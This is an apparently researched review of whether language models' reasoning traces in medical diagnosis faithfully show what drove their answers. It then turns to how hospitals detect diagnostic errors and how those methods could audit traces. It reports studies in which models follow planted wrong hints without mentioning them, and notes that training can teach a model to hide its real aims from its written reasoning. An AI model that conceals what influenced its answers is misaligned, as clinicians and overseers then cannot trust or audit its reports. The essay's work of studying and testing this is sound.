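Kenaston's question for identifying confirmation bias is "Did model miss step to validate if information was appropriate for an answer?" A "yes" means that the text lacks this check, which doesn't show that GPT-4 favoured an earlier diagnosis. The first 600 responses only extracted information from notes, so there was often no diagnosis to favour. Confirmation bias was still the most common specific label, at 25.2% of errors.

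The team nevertheless concludes that GPT-4 attended selectively to data that fitted its first impressions and dismissed contradictory evidence. The labels don't establish this, because a response can lack a check even if the note contains no contradictory evidence. A check missing from the text also doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

Some of Diyasena's labels require even more guesswork. The definition of availability bias includes favouring a diagnosis because it was probably over-represented in the model's training data, which the reviewers could not inspect. The list also separates premature closure from "satisficing", which means accepting the first option that seems good enough. Reviewers can rarely tell from a short explanation of a wrong answer which of the two occurred, if either did.

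Moëll and colleagues call it speculative to assign human error mechanisms to a language model, and say that the biases they found depend on their analysis of the text. Diyasena and colleagues warn that GPT-5.2's visible explanations may not reliably represent its internal process. Liu's reviewers could read only o1's rationales, because OpenAI hides its full traces.

Plainer labels such as "unchecked step" or "ignored finding" would record everything a reviewer can see. If an auditor suspects confirmation bias behind an unchecked step, she can add a finding that contradicts the model's answer and rerun the case. If the model repeatedly keeps its answer and explains the finding away, that is much stronger evidence of bias than a sentence missing from the trace.

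## Does the written reasoning determine the model's answer?

Researchers can't tell whether a model relied on its trace just by reading it. They have to change something and run the model again. Their results suggest that written reasoning is often a poor guide to what determined the answer, although some of the most striking figures measure something other than faithfulness.

### Three tests of faithfulness

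Suppose a model reads the case of the man with chest pain, writes a trace that cites his normal ECG and the relief from the antacid, and answers "reflux".

A researcher can test whether the model needed this trace by editing it. She deletes the sentence about the antacid, or replaces the whole trace with dots, and has the model continue from the edited version. If the model still answers "reflux", it could reach that answer without the removed text.

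She can also remove the antacid from the man's history and have the model start again. If relief from the antacid was an important reason for the answer, the model should now answer "reflux" less often, and its new trace should no longer cite the antacid.

Researchers can plant a hint to test whether a trace leaves out something that influenced the answer. They run the original case, then run it again with an added line such as "a cardiologist thinks this is a panic attack". If the answer switches to "panic attack", the hint probably caused the switch, so they check whether the trace mentions the cardiologist.

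Each test has a result that counts against the trace, but each result also has a more innocent explanation.

| What the researcher changes | Result that counts against the trace | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The trace | The answer stays the same | The model worked out the answer again from the case |
| The case | The answer stays the same without a finding the trace cited | The other findings still support the answer |
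| The prompt, by adding a hint | The answer changes but the trace doesn't mention the hint | The trace is incomplete, but the reasons it gives did matter |

### Removing the findings that a model cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each supported by an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time in the question and asked the model again. They call this removing a reasoning step, but they edited the question, not the reasoning.

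Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer. The team concludes that the stated steps often don't drive the model's predictions, but one of their examples shows that an answer may also stay the same because the remaining text still supports it. In that example, a six-month-old boy has repeated infections, silver hair and white blood cells that contain large, microbe-filled bubbles. Together these point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder, and the model cited all three. When the team blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still described several hospital stays for bacterial infections. Even without that sentence, his hair and blood cells would have pointed to the disease. A doctor would give the same answer to the edited question, even if she had considered the infections in the original.

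The team also reports that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong, and treats this as further evidence that the steps were unfaithful.

| Model | Right at first | Removals that spoiled a right answer | Wrong at first | Removals that corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 5% | 8 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 | 11% | 14 | 14% |
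| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 9% | 11 | 22% |

The correction rates come from only 8 to 14 questions per model, so they are very uncertain. Comparing the two rates is also misleading, because the models had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. For GPT-5, losing 5% of 92 right answers means about 4.6 new errors, while correcting 31% of 8 wrong answers fixes only about 2.5. Overall, the removals lowered accuracy from 92% to 90% for GPT-5, from 86% to 78% for Claude and from 89% to 84% for Gemini.

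A model probably also has lower confidence in the answers it gets wrong, so almost any change to the question could alter them. The team used the models' default settings, under which answers can vary between runs, and doesn't report how often answers changed when the question stayed the same. Some of the changes may therefore be due to chance.

### Acute or chronic mountain sickness?

Experimenters learn more from editing a case if they also read the model's new trace. Xu, Gao and colleagues did this in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) with 14 models and four sets of medical questions. They used 30 kinds of edit, 17 to the trace and 13 to the question.

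One question is which of four drugs prevents acute mountain sickness, the illness climbers get when they ascend too fast. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, identified the illness in its trace, wrote that acetazolamide prevents it, and correctly chose that drug. The team then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, in which people who have lived at high altitude for years make too many red blood cells. But in its new trace, Llama described mountain sickness as "also known as acute mountain sickness", discussed the acute illness, and chose acetazolamide again.

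Xu and colleagues changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding, or reversed a word for severity or duration. They then measured how often neither the trace nor the answer changed, which they call decoupling. The results cover 11 open models because the team didn't store the traces of the three commercial ones.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentioned the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
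| Trace didn't mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

An unchanged answer was often correct, so the 72.9% is weaker evidence against the model than it first appears. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. For instance, acetazolamide also treats chronic mountain sickness, so it is still the best of the four options. In such cases, the only evidence against the model is that its trace doesn't mention the edit, and that omission can be reasonable too. If a question asks how a drug works, it doesn't matter that the patient is now 75 instead of 45. It would help to know how often the traces mentioned the original detail before the edit.

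To check whether their word-matching program was producing the result, the team had another model judge whether each trace used the edited detail in its reasoning. The rate barely changed, at 74.3%, so the program probably didn't miss many traces that used the detail in different words. The check doesn't show that the traces should have used it.

Llama's trace about mountain sickness is clearly faulty, but it may still be faithful. If the model overlooked the new word and answered as if the question were still about the acute illness, the trace accurately records that mistake. An auditor who compared the trace with the question would notice the problem. The decoupling rate therefore counts misreadings of the question along with unfaithful reasoning.

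After 16.6% of the edits, the answer changed but the trace didn't mention the new detail. These cases make up about 85% of the 19.5% of edits that changed the answer. They are more worrying, because a reader of the trace wouldn't know that the edit made a difference. Random variation doesn't explain the changes, because the team set the open models to choose the most probable token every time. Still, a new word can change what a weak model writes for no medical reason.

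The open models were all small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and their average accuracy ranged from 24% to 68%. Two of them wrote traces of only about 21 words, which left little room to mention anything. Without those two, the decoupling rate was 68.5%. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1 had a rate of 50.9%. These figures are weak evidence about the much larger models that hospitals are likely to use.

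### Do models need their traces?

Xu's team also edited the traces by cutting them short, deleting or reordering steps, changing numbers, or inserting irrelevant sentences, and then had the model continue. In 11 of the 14 models, average accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points.

The model could still see the question and restore a missing step, which makes this result less surprising. Some of the edits also did little damage. The program that changed numbers picked one at random, so it might change only the "2" in "Step 2", and one of the inserted sentences was "This kind of problem commonly appears in undergraduate courses." Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, if about as many become right as become wrong.

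A simpler comparison gives stronger evidence. When the team had nine of the open models answer without written reasoning, accuracy rose by a median of only 0.4 points. So most of these models didn't need a trace to reach their scores on exam questions. This fits the earlier finding by Wu and colleagues that reasoning lowered most models' scores on clinical text.

Xu and colleagues call such traces "decorative", meaning that they don't drive the answer. They point out that this is a weaker criticism than calling them unfaithful. A model could use the ECG and the type of pain internally to reach an answer, and then write an accurate account of what it had used. Deleting that account wouldn't change the answer.

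Traces may affect the answer more in difficult cases. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss the argument that a model needs to write down intermediate steps to complete a complex task, which makes the trace part of the computation. They accept that this could make traces more faithful on hard tasks than on easy ones, but warn that a model might rely on its trace in one context and write one without using it in another, so faithfulness has to be tested task by task.

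### Wrong hints that go unmentioned

If the hint in a hint test changes the model's answer, the experimenter knows that the hint influenced the model, so she doesn't have to interpret an unchanged answer, as she might with the other two tests.

Afolabi's team added a line to each question such as "Hint: the correct answer is B". When the hint was wrong, GPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. None of GPT-5's or Gemini's explanations acknowledged the hint, while 51 of Claude's 100 did. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not its explanation acknowledged it.

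These explanations were short rationales, not full traces, because the prompt asked for two to four sentences of reasoning in a fixed format. The team couldn't see any hidden reasoning that came before them. A program checked whether the explanations acknowledged the hint by searching for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it could have missed subtler acknowledgements.

In another of the team's tests, the correct answer to all three worked examples was option B. Earlier research had found that this kind of pattern misled models, but the three models tested here wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Because the pattern had little effect on their answers, their failure to mention it isn't evidence of unfaithfulness.

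Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, tested seven models on a much larger scale, with 1,804 medical questions and seven kinds of hint. These included a user's suggestion, a highlighted option and a supposed clinical guideline. They define faithfulness as follows:

faithfulness = runs where the model switches to the hinted answer and mentions the hint / all runs

Taken literally, this formula can give a higher score to a model that is misled more often. A model that follows 10% of hints and always discloses this scores 0.10. One that follows 80% and discloses this half the time scores 0.40, and one that never follows a hint scores 0. Dividing by the number of switches instead would give the first two models scores of 1 and 0.5, and the third no score. Ji and colleagues report that all seven models showed a trade-off between safety and performance, but this trade-off is hard to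 interpret because their safety score includes this measure of faithfulness.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, examined whether a model's full trace is more open than the answer the user sees, which the results above don't show. They added either a bare assertion of a wrong answer or an invented medical claim that supported it to medical questions. The bare assertion misled all three models more often than the invented claim did. The table, based on 1,153 questions, shows how often the visible response didn't mention each cue.

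| Model | Invented claim not mentioned | Bare assertion not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 10% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 87% |

R1-14B and GPT-OSS-120B also provide full traces, and only 2% to 19% of those omitted the cue. Full traces can therefore be much more informative than the short explanations that Afolabi's team studied. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5.4's traces, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for it.

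But a trace can mention a cue without identifying it as an influence on the answer. For an invented claim, Linzmayer and Elhadad counted a text as mentioning the cue if it repeated the claim, even as the model's own medical knowledge. For a bare assertion, the text had to refer to the assertion itself. This difference in standards may explain part of the gap between the two columns. Under the standard for invented claims, a trace can count as disclosing a false claim even when a doctor reading it would think the model had recalled a fact.

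When a response doesn't mention the cue, the model may also have either chosen the answer the cue suggested or ignored the cue. GPT-5.4 chose the suggested answer in 61% of the responses that didn't mention the bare assertion, but in only 2% of those that didn't mention the invented claim, because it had usually ignored the claim.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, try to identify the misled answers without seeing the cue. They set it so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the answers given without any cue. It caught 78% of the misled answers when reading GPT-OSS-120B's traces, but at most 32% when reading any model's visible responses. The 78% is probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote GPT-4.1-mini's instructions after studying the same data. With only general instructions, it caught 46%.

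### Can a trace omit a hint and still be faithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace by itself doesn't explain the model's answer. They say a faithful trace must meet four conditions. Its steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning and not on something else, the trace must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must follow proper standards such as logic. They allow some flexibility on the last condition, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. A trace that leaves out a decisive hint fails the third condition.

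They also suggest that a trace may omit some of the model's reasoning because a language model carries out many computations in parallel, while a trace is a single sequence of text. They cite research showing that, internally, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining an approximate sum with something like a memorised addition table. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying a digit.

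Researchers often rely on traces anyway. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, 35 of them about medicine. In 14 of those 35, using traces as evidence of how a model reached its answer was central to the paper's methods or safety claims. GPT-4o first classified the papers, and the team checked the medical ones further. The papers date from 2024 and 2025, so practice may have changed since.

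Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of the argument in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They say that any readable account of a model's complex processing has to leave things out, so an unmentioned hint shows that a trace is incomplete but not that it is unfaithful. They tested three small models on general-knowledge questions with three kinds of hint. At least 80% of the traces that led to the hinted answer didn't mention the hint. But when they replaced those traces with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one combination of model and hint. So some of the traces affected the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

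They also had each model write many traces for the same question, and measured how often at least one trace mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a small Gemma model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for almost 90% of questions. The other two models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting or in labels attached to the question.

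The 90% result is less reassuring for an auditor, who usually has only one trace rather than 16. If each trace has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. So the result is compatible with 87% of individual traces leaving the hint out.

Linzmayer and Elhadad provide medical evidence that a trace can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. They selected 40 traces in which R1-14B had reached the wrong answer suggested by the hint but had not mentioned the hint. They cut each trace off at several points, attached the beginning to the same question without the hint, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any extra tendency to choose the wrong answer therefore had to come from the text of the trace.

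The model typically chose the wrong answer half the time once it had the first 35% of the trace for invented claims, and the first 72% for bare assertions. The difference may partly reflect that traces tend to commit to an answer near the end. The study didn't check this by running the same test on traces written without a cue, and it covered only one small model. Still, these traces clearly influenced the model's answer, because their text alone could lead it to the wrong one.

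This supports Zaman and Srivastava's claim that a trace can influence the answer even if it doesn't mention the hint. Barez and colleagues now accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, though they still consider any notable amount of it dangerous. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether a faithful trace must also be complete. A clinical auditor doesn't have to settle that. If a patient's mistaken guess led a model to diagnose reflux, but the trace mentions only the burning pain and the antacid, she will look for the cause of the error in the wrong place, even if every sentence in the trace influenced the answer.

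### How do models compare with doctors?

Doctors' accounts of their reasoning are unreliable too. The family doctors in Plymouth claimed to use many more findings than they seem to have used. In hint tests, models make the opposite mistake and leave out something that affected their answer. People also do this. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, for example, denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice. Since researchers haven't given doctors and models the same test, we can't tell whose accounts are less reliable.

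Barez and colleagues think it is fair to hold models to a higher standard than people anyway. One of their reasons is that training can teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to keep its real aims out of its written reasoning. Another is that researchers can examine a model's internal activity but have no right to inspect a person's thoughts at will.

For an auditor, the most practical difference between a model and a doctor is that she can rerun the model as often as she likes. In the Plymouth study, each doctor had to judge 130 imaginary patients, and the results showed the doctors' general habits but not what determined any particular decision. A model can judge thousands of patients, so researchers could vary the findings independently, as the Plymouth team did, and measure the influence of each one. This would help with the problem in Afolabi's test, where removing one finding often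 left others that pointed to the same diagnosis.

An auditor can also investigate a single decision. She could run the chest-pain case 20 times as written, to see how much the answer varies by chance, and 20 times without the antacid finding. If "reflux" falls from 19 answers to 6, the finding affected the answer. If it falls from 19 to 18, the answer probably didn't depend on the finding, even if the trace cited it. She would need access to the same version of the model, since a newer one might behave differently. She couldn't repeat this test on the emergency physician, who would remember the patient and know how the case had ended.

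## How do hospitals detect diagnostic errors, and how reliable are their methods?

Hospitals look for diagnostic errors in the patient's record and in what happened to the patient afterwards, because they can't have a doctor diagnose the same case again with no memory of it. Most of their methods detect missed opportunities for a correct or earlier diagnosis without anyone needing to know what the doctor was thinking. Root cause analysis and case conferences also try to explain the error, so the doctor's thinking often matters there.

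| Method | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Safer Dx Instrument | The full record, including the patient's later course, and trained reviewers | A verdict on whether there was a missed opportunity |
| Electronic trigger | Searchable records, a warning event such as a readmission, and reviewers to check the results | A list of suspicious records |
| SPADE | Diagnosis codes from thousands of visits and later admissions | A rate of probable harm from misdiagnosis |
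| DEER taxonomy | The full record and trained reviewers | The steps at which the diagnosis went wrong |
| Root cause analysis or case conference | A known bad outcome, the record and staff's accounts | Probable causes and lessons |

### Structured record review

The Safer Dx Instrument is a questionnaire for clinicians who review a patient's record after the event. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* (Al-Mutairi, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) presented the original version, which has 11 statements about the diagnostic process and a final one about whether there was an error. Reviewers use a six-point scale to rate their agreement with each statement, for example that the history suggested another diagnosis which the doctor didn't consider, that nobody acted on warning signs, or that the original differential diagnosis included the final diagnosis.

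A reviewer can rate all of these from the record, although several make sense only to someone who knows the final diagnosis. In the case of the man with chest pain, she would probably agree that the findings should have prompted more tests, without needing to know why his doctors didn't order them.

Al-Mutairi's team had one physician use the instrument on 389 records from a US veterans' health facility. At least two earlier reviewers had read each record and found errors in 129 of them, but the physician didn't know their verdicts. The physician correctly identified 71% of the records with errors (sensitivity) and 90% of those without (specificity).

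Of the records the physician flagged, 78% contained an error. This share, the positive predictive value, would be much lower in ordinary practice, because errors are less common there than in the test records, a third of which contained one. If 50 of 1,000 visits involved an error, a reviewer with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 36 of them, plus about 95 visits without an error. Only 27% of the flagged visits would then contain an error.

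The earlier verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Those reviewers had reached only fair agreement with each other despite extensive training, so the physician may sometimes have been right to disagree with them.

Most of the newer studies use the version described in the *Revised Safer Diagnosis (Safer Dx) Instrument* (2022), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Its developers added a neutral point to the scale, reworded the negative statements and added an item about missed follow-up of test results. The revised version has 13 items, and a score of 5 or more out of 7 on the last item usually counts as a missed opportunity. AHRQ noted in 2022 that nobody had published a validation of this version, so the 71% and 90% figures apply only to the original. The agency recommends using several reviewers who discuss their findings.

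### Do two reviewers find the same errors?

For *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (2021), Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues had two family doctors independently review each of 2,064 consultations at 21 English practices. The reviewers used questions adapted from an early version of Safer Dx. They read the relevant records from at least three months before each consultation to at least nine months after it, because a diagnosis may not prove wrong until much later.

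The team reports a kappa of 0.63, higher than in most comparable studies. However, this kappa measures agreement across three verdicts: no new diagnosis, an accurate new diagnosis, or a missed opportunity. At least one reviewer saw a missed opportunity in 207 consultations, but both did in only 35 of them (17%). If we combine the other two verdicts, the team's counts give a kappa of about 0.25 for whether there was a missed opportunity.

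The reviewers then discussed the consultations that either of them had flagged. They agreed on a missed opportunity in 89, or 4.3% of all consultations, and both dropped the suspicion in about half of the cases they discussed. A verdict reached through discussion doesn't show that another pair of doctors would reach the same one. Agreement on missed opportunities didn't clearly improve with practice either. It fell from 20% in the first half of the review to 13% in the second, although the numbers were small.

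The Swiss hospital study had a similar problem with the revised instrument. Both reviewers independently identified only 18 of its 52 patients with errors. Most of the others came from the 48 cases on which the reviewers first disagreed. Marx and colleagues report a kappa of 0.43 and a score of 0.84 on Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that is lowered less when nearly all records get the same verdict.

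When reviewers disagree about which records contain an error, the disagreement matters more for judging a particular doctor than for estimating how common errors are. In the English study, the lead reviewer flagged 6.6% of consultations and the other reviewers flagged 5.1%, so their rates were similar even though they mostly flagged different consultations.

Agreement can be better in some settings. AHRQ cites a study of the original instrument in a children's intensive care unit, where reviewers agreed on 93.6% of records, with a kappa of 0.72.

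### Electronic triggers

Few hospitals could afford to have doctors review every record. An electronic trigger is a rule that searches records for events that often follow a diagnostic error, such as an unplanned return to the emergency department that ends in admission. Reviewers then read only the flagged records, and they can find errors that nobody reported. According to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, early research relied mostly on malpractice claims and hospitals' own quality reviews, which tend to contain the more harmful errors.

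A trigger for returns within 72 hours would have flagged the man with chest pain if the hospital admitted him when he came back in shock. But most returns don't involve a diagnostic error. A correctly diagnosed illness can get worse, or the patient can come back with an unrelated problem.

Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers*, measured the yield of two triggers in a US network of nine hospitals. Two emergency physicians independently reviewed each of 288 flagged visits and resolved their disagreements, with help from another physician when needed.

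| Trigger | Visits reviewed | Missed opportunities | Physician time per missed opportunity found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent home, then admitted within 72 hours | 191 | 21 (11%) | 45.5 minutes |
| Admitted to an ordinary ward, then moved to intensive care within 24 hours | 97 | 18 (19%) | 26.9 minutes |

The times assume that one physician spends five minutes on each record, the median in the study.

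The yield was even lower in children. Mahajan, White and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*, examined 2,937 flagged records from five US hospitals. A reviewer at each hospital first screened the records quickly and dismissed 95% as very unlikely to involve a missed opportunity. Reviewers then assessed the remaining 151 in full with the revised Safer Dx and found missed opportunities in 76.

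The team calls the process effective because half of the full reviews found a missed opportunity. But that rate is high mostly because doctors had already screened out most of the records that the triggers flagged. Only 2.6% of all flagged records had a confirmed missed opportunity. The team had expected to find about 182 missed opportunities, more than twice as many as it found. Some errors may be among the 2,786 dismissed records, which nobody reviewed in detail. The share of flagged records with a missed opportunity also ranged from 0.6% to 4.4% between hospitals, possibly in part because some reviewers were stricter than others.

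Both teams reviewed only flagged visits, so they can't tell how many errors the triggers missed. If the man with chest pain had died at home or gone to a different hospital, a trigger that searched only the first hospital's records for returning patients wouldn't have found him.

### Finding errors in statistics

*Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)* (Liberman and Newman-Toker, 2018) describes a method that looks for a statistical link between a visit for a symptom and a later diagnosis of a dangerous disease that can cause that symptom, so nobody has to read individual records. The paper's main example is dizziness, which usually has a harmless cause but can be a sign of a stroke.

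Researchers can start with patients in hospital for a stroke and look back at their earlier visits. If emergency departments are missing strokes, unusually many of these patients should turn out to have been sent home recently with a diagnosis of harmless dizziness. Researchers can also start with patients who were sent home with that diagnosis and count how many have a stroke in the following weeks. A minor stroke sharply raises the risk of a major one at first, and the extra risk tapers off within about 90 days, so strokes that follow a missed diagnosis should cluster soon after the visit.

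Both patterns appear in large US datasets. Researchers also check the rate of heart attacks, which dizziness shouldn't predict, because patients sent home with dizziness might be less healthy than average. The heart attack rate doesn't rise after the visit, so general ill health is unlikely to explain the strokes.

The calculation for a hospital is simple:

excess strokes = strokes within 30 days of the visit − strokes expected in 30 days anyway

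The US National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 3614* evaluates a version of this measure. That version estimates the expected number of strokes from the same patients' stroke rate 91 to 360 days after the visit, when a missed stroke should no longer be raising their risk.

The method avoids reviewers' hindsight, but it can't identify which patients were misdiagnosed. It also counts only errors that lead to a recorded harm. Fewer than 20% of people with a minor or temporary stroke have a major one within 90 days, so Liberman and Newman-Toker estimate that there are at least five times as many errors as harms. They cite a study of missed brain haemorrhages in which 37% of the misdiagnosed patients later went to a different hospital, so a hospital that uses only its own data will undercount. The method works poorly for diseases such as diabetes, where harm builds up slowly.

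Small numbers are a bigger problem for comparing hospitals. NQF looked at 967 emergency departments with about 383,000 dizziness discharges over three years. The median reliability of their scores was 0.59, on a scale where 0 means the variation between hospitals is all chance and 1 means it is all real. Reviewers on the forum's methods panel considered 0.7 the threshold. The average department had about 400 discharges, and the average score was about 18 excess strokes per 10,000 discharges, or less than one excess stroke per department in three years. One or two chance events could therefore change a department's score considerably.

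The forum's committee decided in 2021 not to recommend the measure for endorsement, according to NQF's *Comments Received Spring 2021 Cycle*. Before the vote, some members doubted that bedside examinations could reliably detect these strokes in routine practice. Liberman and Newman-Toker accept that nobody has directly validated SPADE against an independent standard. They suggest the most convincing test would be to improve diagnosis and see whether the early cluster of strokes shrinks.

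### Where the process failed

Once reviewers have found an error, they can use the Diagnostic Error Evaluation and Research (DEER) taxonomy to record where the process failed. It divides diagnosis into stages (access to care, history, physical examination, tests, assessment, referral and follow-up) and lists specific failures under each. For the man with chest pain, reviewers might select "failure/delay in ordering needed tests" and "too much weight on coexisting/competing diagnosis". They could check the testing failure against the record, but they would have to judge for themselves how much weight reflux deserved.

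Most errors have several labels. Marx and colleagues found an average of 6.7 contributing factors per error, so reviewers may disagree about which one matters most. *Diagnostic Errors in Initial Misdiagnosis of Foreign Body Aspiration in Children* applied the taxonomy to cases of children who had inhaled an object. It describes the taxonomy as subjective, and the study's reviewers had to discuss which failure was the main one.

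*Prevalence and Causes of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients* compared patients with and without errors, all in hospital under investigation for COVID-19. This comparison makes it more informative than most studies of this kind. Faults in history taking, examination, testing, follow-up, teamwork and assessment were all more common in patients with errors. After adjustment for all the faults together, only assessment faults still predicted errors, and the researchers estimated that eliminating them could prevent 79% of the errors.

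This is weak evidence that poor thinking causes most errors, because the assessment stage includes failing to consider the correct diagnosis, which, as in the Swiss study, nearly restates the error. When the researchers left assessment out of the analysis, they estimated that eliminating faults in any one of history taking, examination or testing could reduce errors by 20% to 37%. These estimates assume that the faults caused the errors, but such faults are easier to check in a record than faults in assessment.

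### Asking why it happened

After a serious event, a hospital may carry out a root cause analysis, in which a team reads the record, interviews staff, reconstructs what happened, traces its causes and then recommends changes. In a morbidity and mortality conference, doctors present a case that went badly and discuss it with colleagues.

Some causes of diagnostic error leave clear evidence, such as a laboratory result that never reached the ward. But to find out why a doctor settled on a diagnosis of reflux, a review team has to rely on her memory of her reasoning or infer it from the notes. People often can't identify what influenced them, and in a vignette study by Zwaan and colleagues, doctors' agreement on which biases a colleague had shown was barely better than chance. Reviews also usually start from a bad outcome, which encourages hindsight bias.

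Reviewers tend to agree less about what someone should have done or was thinking than about what happened. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, different doctors reviewed the same 19 records in two rounds. They agreed fairly well on whether medical care had harmed the patient (an adverse event), but hardly at all on whether the harm was preventable.

| What reviewers judged | Kappa |
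|---|---|
| Whether there was an adverse event | 0.66 |
| Whether there was a missed opportunity (English practices) | about 0.25 |
| Whether there was a diagnostic error (Swiss wards) | 0.43 |
| Whether an adverse event was preventable | 0.03 |
| Which biases the doctor showed (vignettes) | 0.000–0.044 |

Reviewers agreed much better on whether there was an error than on which biases explained it. The comparison is rough because the studies used different cases and kappa depends on how common each verdict is. The figure for preventability is especially uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.55.

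This is only indirect evidence against root cause analysis. Hospitals normally analyse an event once, so they don't learn whether another team would have found the same causes. *Proposal of a Standardized Questionnaire to Structure Clinical Peer Reviews of Mortality* did repeat its reviews for 20 patients who died after pancreatic surgery. The majority verdicts in the repeat reviews matched the original reviews fairly well on whether care could have been better (kappa 0.77) and on the category of the cause of death (0.69).

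Case reviews can be consistent if they use fixed questions and combine several opinions. Individual reviewers were less consistent. In the surgical deaths, on average only 61% of them supported the majority's category of cause. The fixed questions were about complications and causes of death, which are easier to establish than what the surgeon was thinking.

Defenders of cognitive review can argue that it helps with teaching and prevention even if it doesn't measure errors reliably. SPADE might show that a hospital is missing strokes, but Liberman and Newman-Toker acknowledge that linking them to flawed histories or examinations requires more detailed data, such as the text of the records. Talking with the doctors involved may suggest explanations that aren't in any record.

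*Characteristics of Disease-Specific and Generic Diagnostic Pitfalls* shows how such cases can help prevent errors. Its researchers collected diagnostic errors from malpractice claims, incident reports, case conferences and focus groups of specialists in Massachusetts, and looked for pitfalls that recurred within a disease or across several. Doctors can learn from a list of these pitfalls even if reviewers disagree about what caused a particular error.

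This reply supports discussing cases more than it supports naming biases. A conference about the man with chest pain could teach doctors that relief from an antacid doesn't rule out a heart attack. That lesson would be equally useful whether they called the error premature closure or confirmation bias. The training experiments also suggest that this kind of medical knowledge improves diagnosis more than learning to recognise biases does.

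### Language models as reviewers

Since most flagged records contain no error, a program that could rule out some of them would save doctors a lot of time. Marks and colleagues tested this by giving six language models the 288 flagged visits and instructions adapted from Safer Dx. Each model classified whether a visit involved a missed opportunity, estimated the probability of one, and generated a rationale. The table combines the results for both triggers, using the physicians' final verdicts as the standard.

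| Model | Missed opportunities found (of 39) | False alarms (of 249) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | 103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 83 |
| GPT-5 | 18 | 62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 31 |

None of these models could replace the physicians. Claude Sonnet 4 found the most missed opportunities but also raised the most false alarms, while GPT-5 mini overlooked nearly three-quarters of the missed opportunities.

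Yet GPT-5 mini, which missed the most errors, agreed best with the individual physicians, so a hospital that chose its automated reviewer by agreement with doctors would have picked it. GPT-5 mini's average AC1 with the physicians was 0.75, almost as high as their average with each other (0.78), while Claude Sonnet 4's was 0.31. The physicians found no error in most visits, so a model that nearly always answers "no" will usually agree with them.

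The models' probability estimates were more useful than their yes-or-no answers. The team calculated that physicians could skip the visits with the lowest estimates, cutting their reading from 24 hours to 12.2, and still catch at least 80% of the missed opportunities. These figures are probably optimistic, because the team used the same visits to choose the best model and cut-off for each trigger and to calculate the results. The best model was Claude Sonnet 4 for patients who returned and GPT-5 for those moved to intensive care, so a hospital would need to test models separately for each trigger.

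The comparison between models may not be entirely fair either, because the team developed its instructions using Claude Sonnet 4, which could have given that model an advantage. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be defensible, since the physicians could read parts of the record that the models didn't receive, and the physicians agreed with each other on only 82% of visits before discussion.

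In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) found that two older models, given no worked examples, failed to detect clinically relevant errors in radiology reports. Newer models may do better than those in either study. Marks's team evaluated only whether there was a missed opportunity, not the type of error, so its results don't show whether a model can reliably explain why a doctor went wrong.

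## How could those methods be used to audit model traces?

An auditor of model traces first has to find out which patterns are more common when the diagnosis is wrong. She can then use those patterns to pick out the traces that a doctor should read. Hospitals already have methods for both steps, and researchers have tried parts of them on language models. Combining those parts into a single audit is still only a proposal.

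### Finding the patterns that go with errors

The auditor starts with cases whose correct diagnosis became clear later. She matches the ones the model got wrong with a similar number it got right, by main complaint, model version and reasoning setting. Without matching, a harmless pattern could look dangerous because hard cases produce more errors and often longer traces. A doctor who won't be coding the traces should also check that the "wrong" diagnoses are wrong, since flawed questions accounted for 41% of o1's apparent errors on MedQA.

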